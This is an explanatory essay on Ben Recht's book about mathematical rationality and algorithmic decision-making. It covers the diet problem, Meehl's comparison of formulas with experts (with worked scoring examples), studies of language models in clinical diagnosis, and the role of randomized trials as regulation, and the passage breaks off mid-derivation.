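# Ben Recht on statistical rationality and algorithmic decision-making

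## The book's history of mathematical rationality and the view it opposes

Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning and optimization. His book *The Irrational Decision*, which Princeton University Press published in March 2026, is a history of one idea of good decision-making. According to the publisher's summary on Ingram Academic, mathematicians of the 1940s set out to design computers that could act as ideal rational agents, and came to treat every decision as a statistical question of risk. Recht thinks this idea has worked very well on some problems, but that its admirers now apply it to many others it does not suit.

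Recht had published parts of the argument before. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains why statistical formulas often predict better than trained specialists. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* (Recht, 2025) treats clinical trials as a tool institutions use to make rules. He also writes a newsletter, arg min.

Optimization means finding the choice that makes a stated quantity as large or as small as possible within stated limits. A delivery firm that looks for the shortest route past forty addresses is optimizing. When the result of a choice is uncertain, the usual quantity is expected utility: the value of each possible outcome of an act multiplied by its probability, then summed. For an act a with n possible outcomes,

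EU(a) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i given the act, and uᵢ is the value of that outcome to the person choosing. Suppose a farmer can harvest today and get a crop worth 60, or wait a week for a 70 percent chance of a crop worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of rain that cuts it to 20. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so the farmer should wait.

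Recht uses "mathematical rationality" to mean the view that the rational choice is always the one that scores best on a stated numerical objective, with uncertainty treated as calculable risk. The farmer's calculation requires a full list of outcomes, a probability for each, and a single scale of value. Much of Recht's criticism concerns decisions for which nobody has these.

The case for the view is still strong. Anyone who writes down an objective has to say what counts and how much, so other people can see the assumptions and dispute them. An official who decides by feel also weighs one thing against another, but nobody can inspect the weights. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made a version of this point in 1952 against doctors who objected that every patient is unique. In a passage Recht quotes, Hill asked how a doctor could then learn anything from earlier patients. A doctor who does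 so is already counting cases, perhaps only two or three, and the statistician counts more.

A written rule also produces the same result for two people with the same record. That appealed to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who built a points score for parole in Illinois in the 1920s and hoped it would make release fairer and less political. Someone who rejects the calculation still has to choose, and should explain why the other choice is better.

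Recht's named opponents hold the view in different forms. Bultheel (2026), in *The Irrational Decision*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America, describes the psychologist Steven Pinker as taking rationality to be the main force behind human behavior and a model for organizing society. The statistician Andrew Gelman gave a milder summary of Pinker's view in *I like Steven Pinker’s new book. Here’s why* (2021), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. In that summary, people do fall for cognitive illusions, but they also look for reasons for what they believe and do, which is itself a sign of rationality. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, praises a loose community of gamblers, investors and technologists who think in probabilities and revise them as news comes in. The economist Richard Thaler made his name by documenting how people fail to be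 rational, but he measures them against the same standard as Pinker and Silver. He counts a departure from the calculated answer as an error, and recommends "nudges", small changes in how institutions present choices, to correct for it.

### The diet problem

Recht's history begins with research for the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann's work on random processes and prediction gave engineers a way to quantify uncertainty and to build machines that corrected their own course. Military planners needed to divide limited supplies among many uses. In 1947 George Dantzig, who had worked for the US Air Force during the war, produced a general method for such problems, which he called the simplex algorithm. It solves linear programs, which are optimization problems where the objective and all the limits are sums of quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number.

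Dantzig wanted a real problem to test it on. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) retells what followed, largely in Dantzig's own words. The economist George Stigler had asked in 1945 how little a person could spend on food in a year and still get adequate nutrition. He took nine requirements from a National Research Council report, among them 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein and 75 milligrams of vitamin C a day, and he took the prices of 77 foods from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The worked version in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem* measures each food by the money spent on it, which makes the problem short to write:

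minimize x₁ + x₂ + … + x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i from 1 to 9, and no x below zero.

Here xⱼ is the daily spending on food j, aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient i in a dollar's worth of that food, and bᵢ is the daily requirement for nutrient i.

Stigler knew of no direct way to solve this. He eliminated any food that some mixture of the others beat on every count, experimented with the few that remained, and arrived at $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. In the fall of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards ran the simplex method on the same data. Geometrically, the diets that meet the nine requirements form a many-sided region in 77 dimensions, and at least one cheapest diet is at a corner of it. The method moves from a corner to a cheaper neighboring corner until no neighbor is cheaper. The calculation took nine clerks with desk calculators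 about 120 person-days and produced a diet costing $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's. Google (2016) reported that a solver on an ordinary computer needed 300 milliseconds.

Stigler's diet consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and 285 pounds of dried navy beans a year. Recht calls this diet optimal in the BCG Henderson Institute podcast episode *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*. The exact optimum has liver instead of evaporated milk, but the error doesn't affect his argument. "You wouldn't call that a diet," Recht says. It is monotonous because a corner of the region has at most nine foods, one for each requirement, and adding a tenth doesn't improve the objective.

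Stigler would have agreed. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone." The low-cost diets that professional dieticians drew up at the time cost two or three times as much as his, and he attributed the difference to palatability, variety, prestige and other cultural matters. He thought it useful to price the body's needs separately. This is a fair example of a useful explicit objective, because without the bare minimum nobody could have said how much of the spending on a "low-cost" diet went to taste. He also acknowledged that his price list had almost no fresh fruit, that science had not yet settled the body's needs, and that one variety of apple could have four times the vitamin C of another.

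Dantzig's attempt to plan his own diet with a linear program went less smoothly. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight. He set out to maximize the feeling of fullness on under 1,500 calories a day, measuring fullness by the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into an IBM 701 at the RAND Corporation. The first day's solution was a slightly odd supper plus 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data source listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water, spat it out, and asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the next solution included two pounds of bran a day. After he capped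 bran, the solution included two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then took over, borrowed some ideas from the computer's menus, and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

The doctor's remark is very close to Recht's point, because people knew a sensible limit on salt that no table recorded. The story also partly supports his opponents, since each absurd menu was obvious at a glance, Dantzig could fix each with one more limit, and the computer's output did help Anne Dantzig plan the meals. Errors that nobody notices are more worrying, and Conversable Economist warns that flawed results may not be so obvious. If the faulty entry had concerned a vitamin instead of vinegar, Anne Dantzig might have cooked the supper without noticing the error.

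### From chips and games to machine learning

Optimization did much better with electronics. A chip designer has to place a very large number of components and wire them together. Engineers made this manageable by building circuits out of "standard cells", ready-made blocks of regular shape, and arranging them with a technique called simulated annealing. The program starts from some layout, tries random changes, and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't settle too soon on a mediocre one, but it keeps fewer of these as the run goes on. In Recht's telling, this was the core technique of Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, whose work led to the founding of Solomon Design Automation in 1983 and to a new era of chip design. The improved chips then ran better optimization programs, which helped engineers improve chips further.

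Recht attributes the success to chips being "hermetically sealed and perfectly controlled", whereas societies contain people. The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes the passage in *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review in Programmable Mutter. Machines are not always perfectly controlled either. Recht discusses a 1989 lecture by Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, on systems that behave well under a simplified linear model until a small disturbance sends them out of control.

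Recht devotes a long chapter to game theory, the mathematics of choosing well against an opponent who is also choosing, and follows the attempts to make computers play checkers, chess, Go and poker. Daphne Koller found ways to shrink poker enough to make it nearly solvable, but later gave up game theory. She told Recht that when she had to model people in simulations of complex systems, treating their decisions as random got her 90 percent of the way. Professional poker players began to memorize tables of expected values from poker-solving software, and in Farrell's reading, the theory optimized the players more than the game.

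The next two chapters cover randomized trials, which Recht regards as mainly a tool of regulation, and machine learning. He explains machine learning by asking the reader to imagine a spreadsheet in which new rows will arrive with one column blank. The task is to write a formula that fills in that column. To find it, one tests many formulas on the existing rows, with the known answers hidden, and keeps the most accurate. Bill Highleyman's work on recognizing printed characters in the early 1960s already took this form. Large language models, in Recht's account, belong to the same family and descend from Claude Shannon's work on predicting the next letter or word of English. Recht includes his own research in this history. In a footnote, which Jacob Kuppermann mentions in Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational*, he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once mocked it as a revival of optimization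 from the 1930s.

Recht ends the history with psychologists, first discussing Paul Meehl's comparison of formulas with expert judgment. He then contrasts Daniel Kahneman, who studied people's systematic errors, with Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people decide well under pressure. In the last chapter, Recht gives his own view of how to divide decisions between people and machines.

### When a problem suits optimization

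In the book, Recht gives several versions of his test for when to optimize. Jeremy Kun, a programmer and mathematician who reviewed the book in April 2026, reduces them to three conditions. The objective must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time. The people affected must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough for practical purposes, even if it leaves some things out. Somebody must be able to express the problem as an optimization.

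The diet problem meets the last requirement perfectly but fails the second, since hardly anyone would agree to eat the result. Public budgets fail an earlier requirement. If half a town wants a playground and the other half wants a fire station, there is no agreed quantity to maximize, and Recht concludes that "we can't optimize a trade-off." Taken literally, that is too strong. Optimization can rule out any plan that gives the town less of both than another plan would, and it can show how much fire protection the town would have to give up for a playground. But it can't choose among the remaining plans until somebody decides how much weight to give each goal, which is what the town disagrees about.

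Recht has a separate list of five questions for machine learning, which Rushton reproduces in *Reading Benjamin Recht's The Irrational Decision*. They are whether there should be a stable rule for sorting the cases, whether the program is too hard for anyone to write by hand, whether there is plenty of data, whether mistakes do little harm, and whether there is a great deal of computing power. Rushton answers yes to all five for predicting a protein's structure from its chemical sequence, one of the field's great successes. Driving is harder because mistakes can kill and, Recht says, nobody knows how to turn "good driver" into a clean statistical outcome. Yet Farrell, in *Programmable Mutter*, observes that engineers keep widening the range of places where self-driving works, more or less by brute force. He also reads Recht as conceding that the only sure way to learn whether machine learning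 can handle a problem is to build something that does. If so, the five questions are a good guide to where to start, but weak grounds for predicting that machine learning will never solve a particular problem.

The National Resident Matching Program, Recht's favorite social success, also fits his recipe loosely. It assigns new American doctors to hospitals using rankings submitted by both sides. In the textbook procedure, each doctor applies to a first choice. Each hospital holds on to its best applicants so far, up to the number of its places, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This repeats until there are no more rejections. At the end, no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they have. Participants only had to accept a procedure, which is easier than agreeing on a shared numerical objective that weighs one doctor's happiness against another's.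 Hedgecock, in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, notes that Recht also credits such methods with improving the allocation of school places and organs for transplant.

### Kun's objection about computing

Kun largely agrees with Recht that people overplay mathematical rationality. His complaint is that "computing is a sideshow" in a book whose subtitle is *How We Gave Computers the Power to Choose for Us*. The failures that Recht describes include nudge policies, school closures during COVID-19, some cancer screening, and rigid habits of testing in medicine, and Kun says that people could have committed every one of them with pencil and paper. The academics of the 1960s and 1970s who dreamed of a computed utopia were, he says, mostly not the people who later ran the medical boards or made behavioral economics into policy. If a line runs from one group to the other, he did not find the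 evidence for it in the book. He finds the doctor match no better as an example, because the procedure is simple enough to carry out by telephone in a seven-hour day. (He adds that computers came into the match only in 1997. That looks like a confusion: Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, describe a vote to replace the existing algorithm with a newly designed one.)

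Kun seems to be right about the examples. The diet problem supports him, since nine clerks with desk calculators produced the answer. But the 120 person-days it took also support Recht a little, because Kun reports that the figure became an argument for funding digital computers. A method that occupies nine people for weeks does not spread through a society. Bultheel reads Recht as making roughly that claim, that computers let people carry out an old ideal of calculated choice on a large scale. Because this claim is about the labor and scale of calculation, it can be true even if each individual mistake would have been possible on paper. The later half of the history, on trials and behavioral economics, still lacks the evidence that Kun asks for.

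Kun also thinks contemporary cases, such as software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, would have made Recht's argument better. Recht discusses that software in his 2025 paper on Meehl, including the criticism that it makes decisions about people's rights opaque, but the book mentions this literature only briefly.

Kun raises a second, more technical objection in a footnote. He works on compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. Their goals are clear and measurable: correct output, speed, and low memory and power use. Kun says Recht implies that such a problem can be solved just by applying computing power. But nobody optimizes a whole program at once. Compilers work through it in separate passes, mostly by rules of thumb, because programmers will not wait long for the result.

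That does weaken a strong version of Recht's recipe, in which computation will solve any problem that meets the conditions, because it leaves out the condition that the improvement must be worth the effort of finding the best answer. It doesn't affect the weaker version, in which the conditions are necessary but may not be enough. Chip layout has the same limitation, since simulated annealing finds good layouts but doesn't guarantee the best one. The compiler may also meet the first condition less cleanly than Kun supposes, because speed, memory and power conflict, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

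Other reviewers were more favorable, though several have ties to Recht. Farrell calls him a mate, Reboot co-hosted the book's launch, and the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho attended the launch party. In Reboot, Kuppermann reads the book as being more about an ideology than about machines, and compares mathematical rationality to a hammer that people have begun to use on screws and boards. On that reading, Kun's first objection counts against little more than the subtitle.

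Cho comes closer to showing the link that Kun could not find. Cho, in *The Irrational Decision by Recht [2026]* writes that years of training predictors to reduce their average error had given him a general habit of finding something measurable and then optimizing it. He began to doubt the habit after a run of events that averages had not prepared him for, including thyroid cancer in his thirties. He says people wrongly assume that a result that is best on average holds for each of them. He quotes the book's line "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." His account is one man's testimony, but it describes a habit of mind passing from computer work into the rest of life.

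Kun also asks what Recht means when he says that there are ways of knowing that formal science does not capture. He thinks Recht had a better example in a series in arg min on how researchers discovered vitamins before statistical trials existed, which Recht left out of the book because it came too early for the story. Kun and Hedgecock both think Recht writes too little about money and power. Kun would look first at politics and at companies that put growth ahead of everything before blaming a theory of rationality.

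Dan Davies, in Back of Mind's *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, is more sympathetic to optimization, which he compares to a hammer. He says the hammer was a great invention, and that it made sense for its owners to look for nails, or even to redesign furniture to use more of them. He thinks the loop between chips and optimization explains why people in AI find it natural to expect that AI will solve AI's own problems. He is more interested in the drawback of the redesign, and his argument is one that Recht found in Meehl. Once someone has fixed what to measure and what counts as success, any departure from the optimizer's answer is worse by definition, so the evidence will always favor the algorithm.

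## Whether formulas make better decisions than experts

The argument that Davies takes from Recht began with Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl argued that a simple formula does at least as well as a trained specialist on questions such as whether an applicant will do well in law school, whether a prisoner will commit another crime on parole, or whether a depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide outside a hospital. Recht accepts this finding but disagrees with people who extend it to questions that Meehl left out.

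Recht draws three conditions for comparing specialists with formulas from Meehl's book. The question has only a few possible answers, often just yes or no. The specialist and the formula use the same recorded data, which can include impressions from an interview if somebody has written them down in a usable form. They are judged by their average performance over many cases. Under these conditions, Meehl compared actuarial rules, which predict a case from how often the outcome occurred in similar recorded cases, with clinical judgment, a specialist's informal prediction. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions and never proposed to do away with them.

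The earliest study Meehl found was Ernest Burgess's work on parole in Illinois. Burgess chose 21 factors, including age, type of offense and whether the man had held a job. He gave each man a 1 or a 0 on each factor and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

Burgess also compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists, using 1,000 men who had appeared before the parole board. When the psychiatrists thought a man was unlikely to violate parole, the first was right 85 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. When they thought a violation was likely, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time. Burgess's rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. It was right about 86 percent of the men it predicted would succeed, but only 51 percent of those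 it predicted would violate, which roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. The rule also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain and skip it. But Recht doesn't say whether Burgess chose the factors by looking at these same men, which would make the score look more accurate than it was.

Later surveys of the research also found that formulas usually match or beat clinicians. William Grove and colleagues (2000) compiled 136 predictions. Formulas were ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two were within about five points in 48 percent, and clinicians were clearly ahead in less than 6 percent. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that statistical methods did better in 52 percent of 48 predictions, the two were about even in 38 percent, and clinicians did better in 10 percent. Recht sometimes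 writes that statistical prediction is never worse, which slightly overstates these results. Ties also favor formulas, because a formula is usually cheaper than a specialist.

### Why the formula wins

Recht thinks the result is true almost by definition, and he shows why with a standard argument from decision theory. Take N people. Person i has a record xᵢ, which contains everything the predictor may use, and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. The predictor gives a number pᵢ for each person. Everyone agrees in advance on a score S(p, y), which measures how bad it is to predict p when the outcome is y. The aim is to get the lowest average:

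average score = (1/N) × [S(p₁, y₁) + S(p₂, y₂) + … + S(p_N, y_N)]

Under Meehl's rules, two people with identical records must get the same prediction. So we can sort people into groups with identical records. Say the group with record x has nₓ members, of whom a fraction qₓ reoffend, and that everyone in it gets the prediction pₓ. Collecting the terms group by group gives

average score = the sum over all groups of (nₓ/N) × [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

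Each pₓ appears in only one bracket, so we can pick the best prediction for each group separately. The bracket contains only one fact about the people in the group, their outcome rate qₓ, so the best prediction depends only on that rate, whatever the score.

The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y, or (p − y)². A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. With this score, the bracket simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's rate, q. The error that remains is q(1 − q).

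Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A formula that uses only the records must give them all the same prediction. The best one is 0.3, which has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now suppose a parole officer who has met the parolees divides them into two equal groups and correctly predicts that 10 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other will reoffend. The errors for the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, for an average of 0.17. The officer does better than the formula by using information that isn't in the records.

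Recht's term for the way a chosen measure of success already fixes the best procedure is "metrical determinism". The same 100 men show how much depends on the measure:

| Measure (lower is better) | Best single prediction for all 100 | Its score | Score with the officer's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Number of wrong yes-or-no predictions | Won't reoffend | 30 | 30 |
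| The same, with each missed reoffense counted three times | Will reoffend | 70 | 40 |

The men are the same in every row, but the value of the officer's knowledge depends on how we count errors. If we count all errors equally, the knowledge doesn't help, because either guess about the second half is equally likely to be wrong. If a missed reoffense counts as three errors, the best single prediction reverses and the officer's knowledge becomes very valuable.

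Recht calls the contest rigged, mostly because it uses averages. In this example the shared record matters more than the averages, since the officer wins on averages under two of the three measures. An expert who really knows something extra can win Meehl's contest, and clinicians did win in a small share of the studies.

The proof also assumes that the rates are known, which is only possible once the outcomes are in. A real rule has to estimate them from earlier cases. If half of a small earlier group happened to reoffend, the rule would predict 0.5 for the 100 parolees and score 0.25. Someone with no special insight who guessed 0.35 would do better. Recording more factors makes the problem worse. Burgess's 21 factors allow more than two million different records, so a sample of 1,000 men leaves nearly every group empty. Adding up the points cuts this to 22 possible totals, but it treats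 very different men as alike. The result only roughly approximates the rule in the proof, so the claim that it will beat a psychiatrist rests on the studies.

### When the expert knows more

Meehl knew that a clinician might notice something the table lacks. His example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero. But Meehl argued that we can count how often clinicians are right when they announce an exception. If they do worse than the table, we should ignore them, and so "always the actuary will have the final word."

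In the parole example, the officer could write "low" or "high" next to each name. The note would then be part of the record, and a formula that used it would also score 0.17. This is a good answer to experts who claim special insight but won't let anyone check it. It also means the formula still needs the expert, because it can't score 0.17 without the officer's notes.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this idea into a procedure. They find groups of cases that no algorithm in a given class can distinguish, and test whether an expert's predictions still track the outcomes within each group. If so, they add the expert's prediction to the formula. They prove that, apart from a small error term, this lowers the squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's prediction and the outcome. For the parole officer,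 the covariance is 0.10, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, exactly the difference between 0.21 and 0.17.

One study compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, neither group was clearly better. But every algorithm reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays, and the radiologists correctly recognized that some of those patients didn't have one. On those 148 X-rays, all three radiologists beat all eight algorithms on a correlation measure that gives no credit for reporting a collapse in every patient.

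The value of this again depends on the measure. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were sick and 42 were healthy. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 sick ones, for a total of one more correct answer than the algorithms, which called everyone sick. A hospital much more concerned about missed cases than false alarms might still prefer the algorithms.

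Letting experts overrule a formula whenever they like is also risky. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his notes *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) that formulas have outperformed even experts who could see the formula's answer, apparently because the experts relied too much on their own judgment. Alur and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using past results to determine when the expert's view counts.

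### The costs of automated decisions

Recht's other objections concern what happens after an institution adopts a formula. One is that formulas become less accurate as the population changes. Technology companies retrain their systems constantly for this reason, but Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. A defender of rules can reply that a doctor's experience also becomes outdated, and that few doctors keep a tally of their predictions. With a written rule, a hospital can at least measure the decline and update the numbers, though Recht's evidence suggests that many don't.

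He also worries, following Gary Klein, that specialists who defer to software all day will lose their skills, grow tired of it and become complacent. The best reply is that not every specialist is good. Shalizi suggests that a rule that is useless to a good clinician might still help a bad one, though he thinks this would be very hard to assess. The loss of skill is a problem even for Meehl's position, because someone still has to notice the "broken legs", the exceptional cases that a formula misses.

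The sharpest disagreement is about discretion. Recht points out that family doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that no formula records. But discretion also lets in prejudice, favoritism and inconsistency. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used five cases for which 553 medical practitioners had estimated the probability of a disease. The practitioners' estimates varied far more than those of two language models. One model's estimates will naturally vary less than those of 553 people, but defenders of rules want that consistency. Shalizi adds that voters can control a public formula for predicting crime, and researchers can improve it, even if it is no fairer than a judge. That is less true of the modern software that critics call opaque.

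Whether to allow discretion depends on how well people use what they know, which is hard to find out. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, consider clinical guidelines, which use fewer facts than the doctor sees. Perfectly rational doctors should make their own choices, but real doctors might do better with the guideline. Suppose treatments A and B would each cure 60 percent of patients, but nobody knows how much the two groups overlap. Ordering either treatment for everyone cures 60 percent. By the paper's formula, leaving the choice to doctors could cure anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Manski and Sheshinski conclude that planners rarely know enough to say which policy is best.

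Recht's last objection is that deciding by averages ignores the person affected. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar argument in 1942. If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life make it certain that he will or certain that he won't. But the people deciding can't see all those causes, so a patient who wants the best chance of recovery has good reason to choose the procedure with the better record on similar patients. Recht's objection is stronger when the average leaves out something that matters to the person, as when a score counts only new crimes and gives no weight to a needless year in prison.

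Predicting is also different from deciding. Shalizi recommends the legal scholar Sonja Starr's argument that the risk of reoffending under current conditions is different from how that risk depends on the sentence. A parole board could learn from Burgess's points which men tended to reoffend, but not whether another year in prison would make them less likely to. In his newsletter piece *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, Recht (2026) makes a related complaint that forecasters present their Brier scores first, as if accurate prediction proved understanding. He thinks that to learn quickly how the world works, people have to intervene in it and see what happens.

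### An algorithm against managers in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested the value of managers' discretion at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a backlog of legal cases against firms in 2023. Managers normally decided which analyst would handle each case. For the experiment, 39 randomly chosen analysts continued to get their cases from managers, while 56 got lists from an algorithm. The algorithm divided the cases in each economic sector evenly and at random, then calculated which ones each analyst had time for. It did this 100 times, and the agency used the version predicted to finish the most cases by the end of the year.

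Analysts finished 44.1 percent of cases on time when managers assigned them and 37.8 percent when the algorithm did. After adjustment for differences in cases and analysts, the algorithm lowered the on-time rate by about 5 percentage points (p ≈ 0.07), which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The managers also had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have helped them.

The likely explanation is that managers gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm mostly didn't, and most of the loss seems to have come from complex cases. Managers also knew who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure, which the agency's data didn't show. The data did include years of experience, but the algorithm didn't use them, and it could hardly have done so for the 34 analysts the agency hadn't yet hired. A better algorithm might have closed some of the gap.

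This result doesn't contradict Meehl, because the managers knew more than the algorithm and the task was to match people with work, not to predict one of a few outcomes. It does support Recht's warning about automating decisions that rely on unrecorded knowledge. The software worked better when it only showed suggested completion dates, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León also cite research on cash transfers and anti-corruption monitoring where reducing officials' discretion helped by limiting favoritism and leakage. The value of discretion depends a lot on what officials know and whose interests they serve.

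### Language models and open-ended questions

Meehl's exemption for open-ended questions looks much weaker now. Recht treats modern AI as a descendant of actuarial rules, and language models can read a doctor's notes and list possible diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues tested this on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians each suggested diagnoses from the written records at three stages of care. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. At the first stage, when the records contained the least information, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1 percent of cases, against 55.3 and 50.0 percent for the physicians. At admission to the hospital, the figures were 81.6, 78.9 and 69.7 percent.

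o1 dates from 2024, and newer models do well on treatment too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives scores out of 100 for primary care cases. The best model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, scored 90.3 for choosing tests and examinations and 86.6 for initial treatment. Physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2.

So the limit to multiple-choice questions no longer holds, at least for diagnosis from written records. Meehl's other two conditions still held in the Boston study, since both sides had the same text and graders turned each open-ended answer into a number that could be averaged. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, stressed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. A doctor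 at the bedside can also see how distressed a patient is, which the text may leave out. One of the main attractions of Burgess's points is that anyone can check how the rule reached its answer, which isn't true of a language model.

Doctors who work with a model don't always get the full benefit of it. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, physicians scored a median of 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. This fits Shalizi's remark about experts who trust themselves too much, although the trial didn't test that explanation. A more structured approach worked better in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each gave an opinion, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Accuracy rose from 75 percent with the usual resources to between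 82 and 85 percent. The AI alone scored 90 percent, not significantly different from the joint scores, so there was no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

It is less clear that better answers lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that randomly gave some clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya help from a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of those whose clinicians had the help and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favored the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Failures were rare, which left little room for improvement. The clinicians still made the decisions, so the trial did not test how the model would have done alone.

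## What randomized trials are for

The Kenyan study was a randomized controlled trial (RCT), an experiment that assigns people or groups to a treatment or a comparison by chance. Many doctors and economists regard RCTs as the best way to find out what causes what, but Recht thinks institutions mostly use them to make rules.

The usual view starts from a simple problem. If doctors choose who gets a new drug, they may pick patients who are strong enough to tolerate it, and those patients would have done better anyway. Researchers can adjust for age or weight, but not for differences that nobody recorded. Chance assignment ignores all of these. Write Yᵢ(1) for patient i's outcome with the drug and Yᵢ(0) for the outcome without it. Nobody ever sees both. But if we average over all the ways the coin tosses could have come out,

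average outcome of the treated − average outcome of the untreated = average of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over all patients

and the right-hand side is the drug's average effect. A single set of tosses can still put more of the sickest patients in one group. That error tends to shrink as the trial grows, though, and statisticians can work out how large it is likely to be. Adjusting recorded data gives no such assurance about causes that nobody has thought of.

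A clinician quoted in *Would we be better off if randomized clinical trials had never been born?* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, makes a practical case for randomized trials. He says the outlook for almost every common disease has improved since he began practicing in 1987. He credits the improvement to a large number of trials, and argues that small gains add up.

### Trials as regulation

Recht agrees that random assignment removes bias. But in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*, he calls causation a secondary concern when institutions use trials. Drug companies want to sell drugs, engineers at technology companies want to launch features and get promoted, and academics want to publish. Regulators, data science teams and journals use statistical tests to limit what they approve. Bradford Hill, who designed the first randomized clinical trial in 1946 and advised the US Food and Drug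 Administration (FDA), also saw trials as a way to inform policy. When he wrote for doctors, he hardly ever mentioned p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing.

Recht uses the term "ex ante policy" for a statistical rule that people fix before collecting data and that determines what they will do for each result. He contrasts it with "ex post inference", drawing conclusions about what is true after seeing the data. Mathematicians can prove theorems about ex ante policies, for example that people who follow a given rule will approve few useless drugs in the long run. Recht thinks there are no such guarantees for ex post inference, where scientists rely on judgment and the habits of their field.

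A rule fixed in advance has other advantages. A company can't change the test after a bad result, and anyone who wants a stricter standard can propose one. Patients may accept a lottery as fair even though some of them will get the worse treatment. Recht's definition also covers expected-utility rules, such as a hospital's policy of treating anyone whose test result indicates that the expected benefit of treatment exceeds its expected cost.

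Recht's main example of an ex ante policy is American drug approval. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. Recht says the FDA and drug companies came to read this as requiring two randomized trials, each significant at the 0.05 level, although nobody wrote that down explicitly.

### A worked approval rule

Recht writes the significance test as a rule about correlation. Let X be 1 for each patient who gets the drug and 0 for the others, and let Y be 1 for each patient who recovers. With n patients, the regulator approves the drug if

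R(X, Y) ≥ t/√n

where R is the correlation between treatment and recovery, and t is a number chosen in advance. If the drug does nothing, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n in one direction or the other. Setting t at 1.96 therefore puts the bar at about twice the usual size of an accident, which matches the 0.05 level.

Take 200 treated and 200 untreated patients. The bar is 1.96/√400 = 0.098. When the groups are equal, and a treated and b untreated patients recover, the correlation is

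R = (a − b)/√((a + b)(n − a − b))

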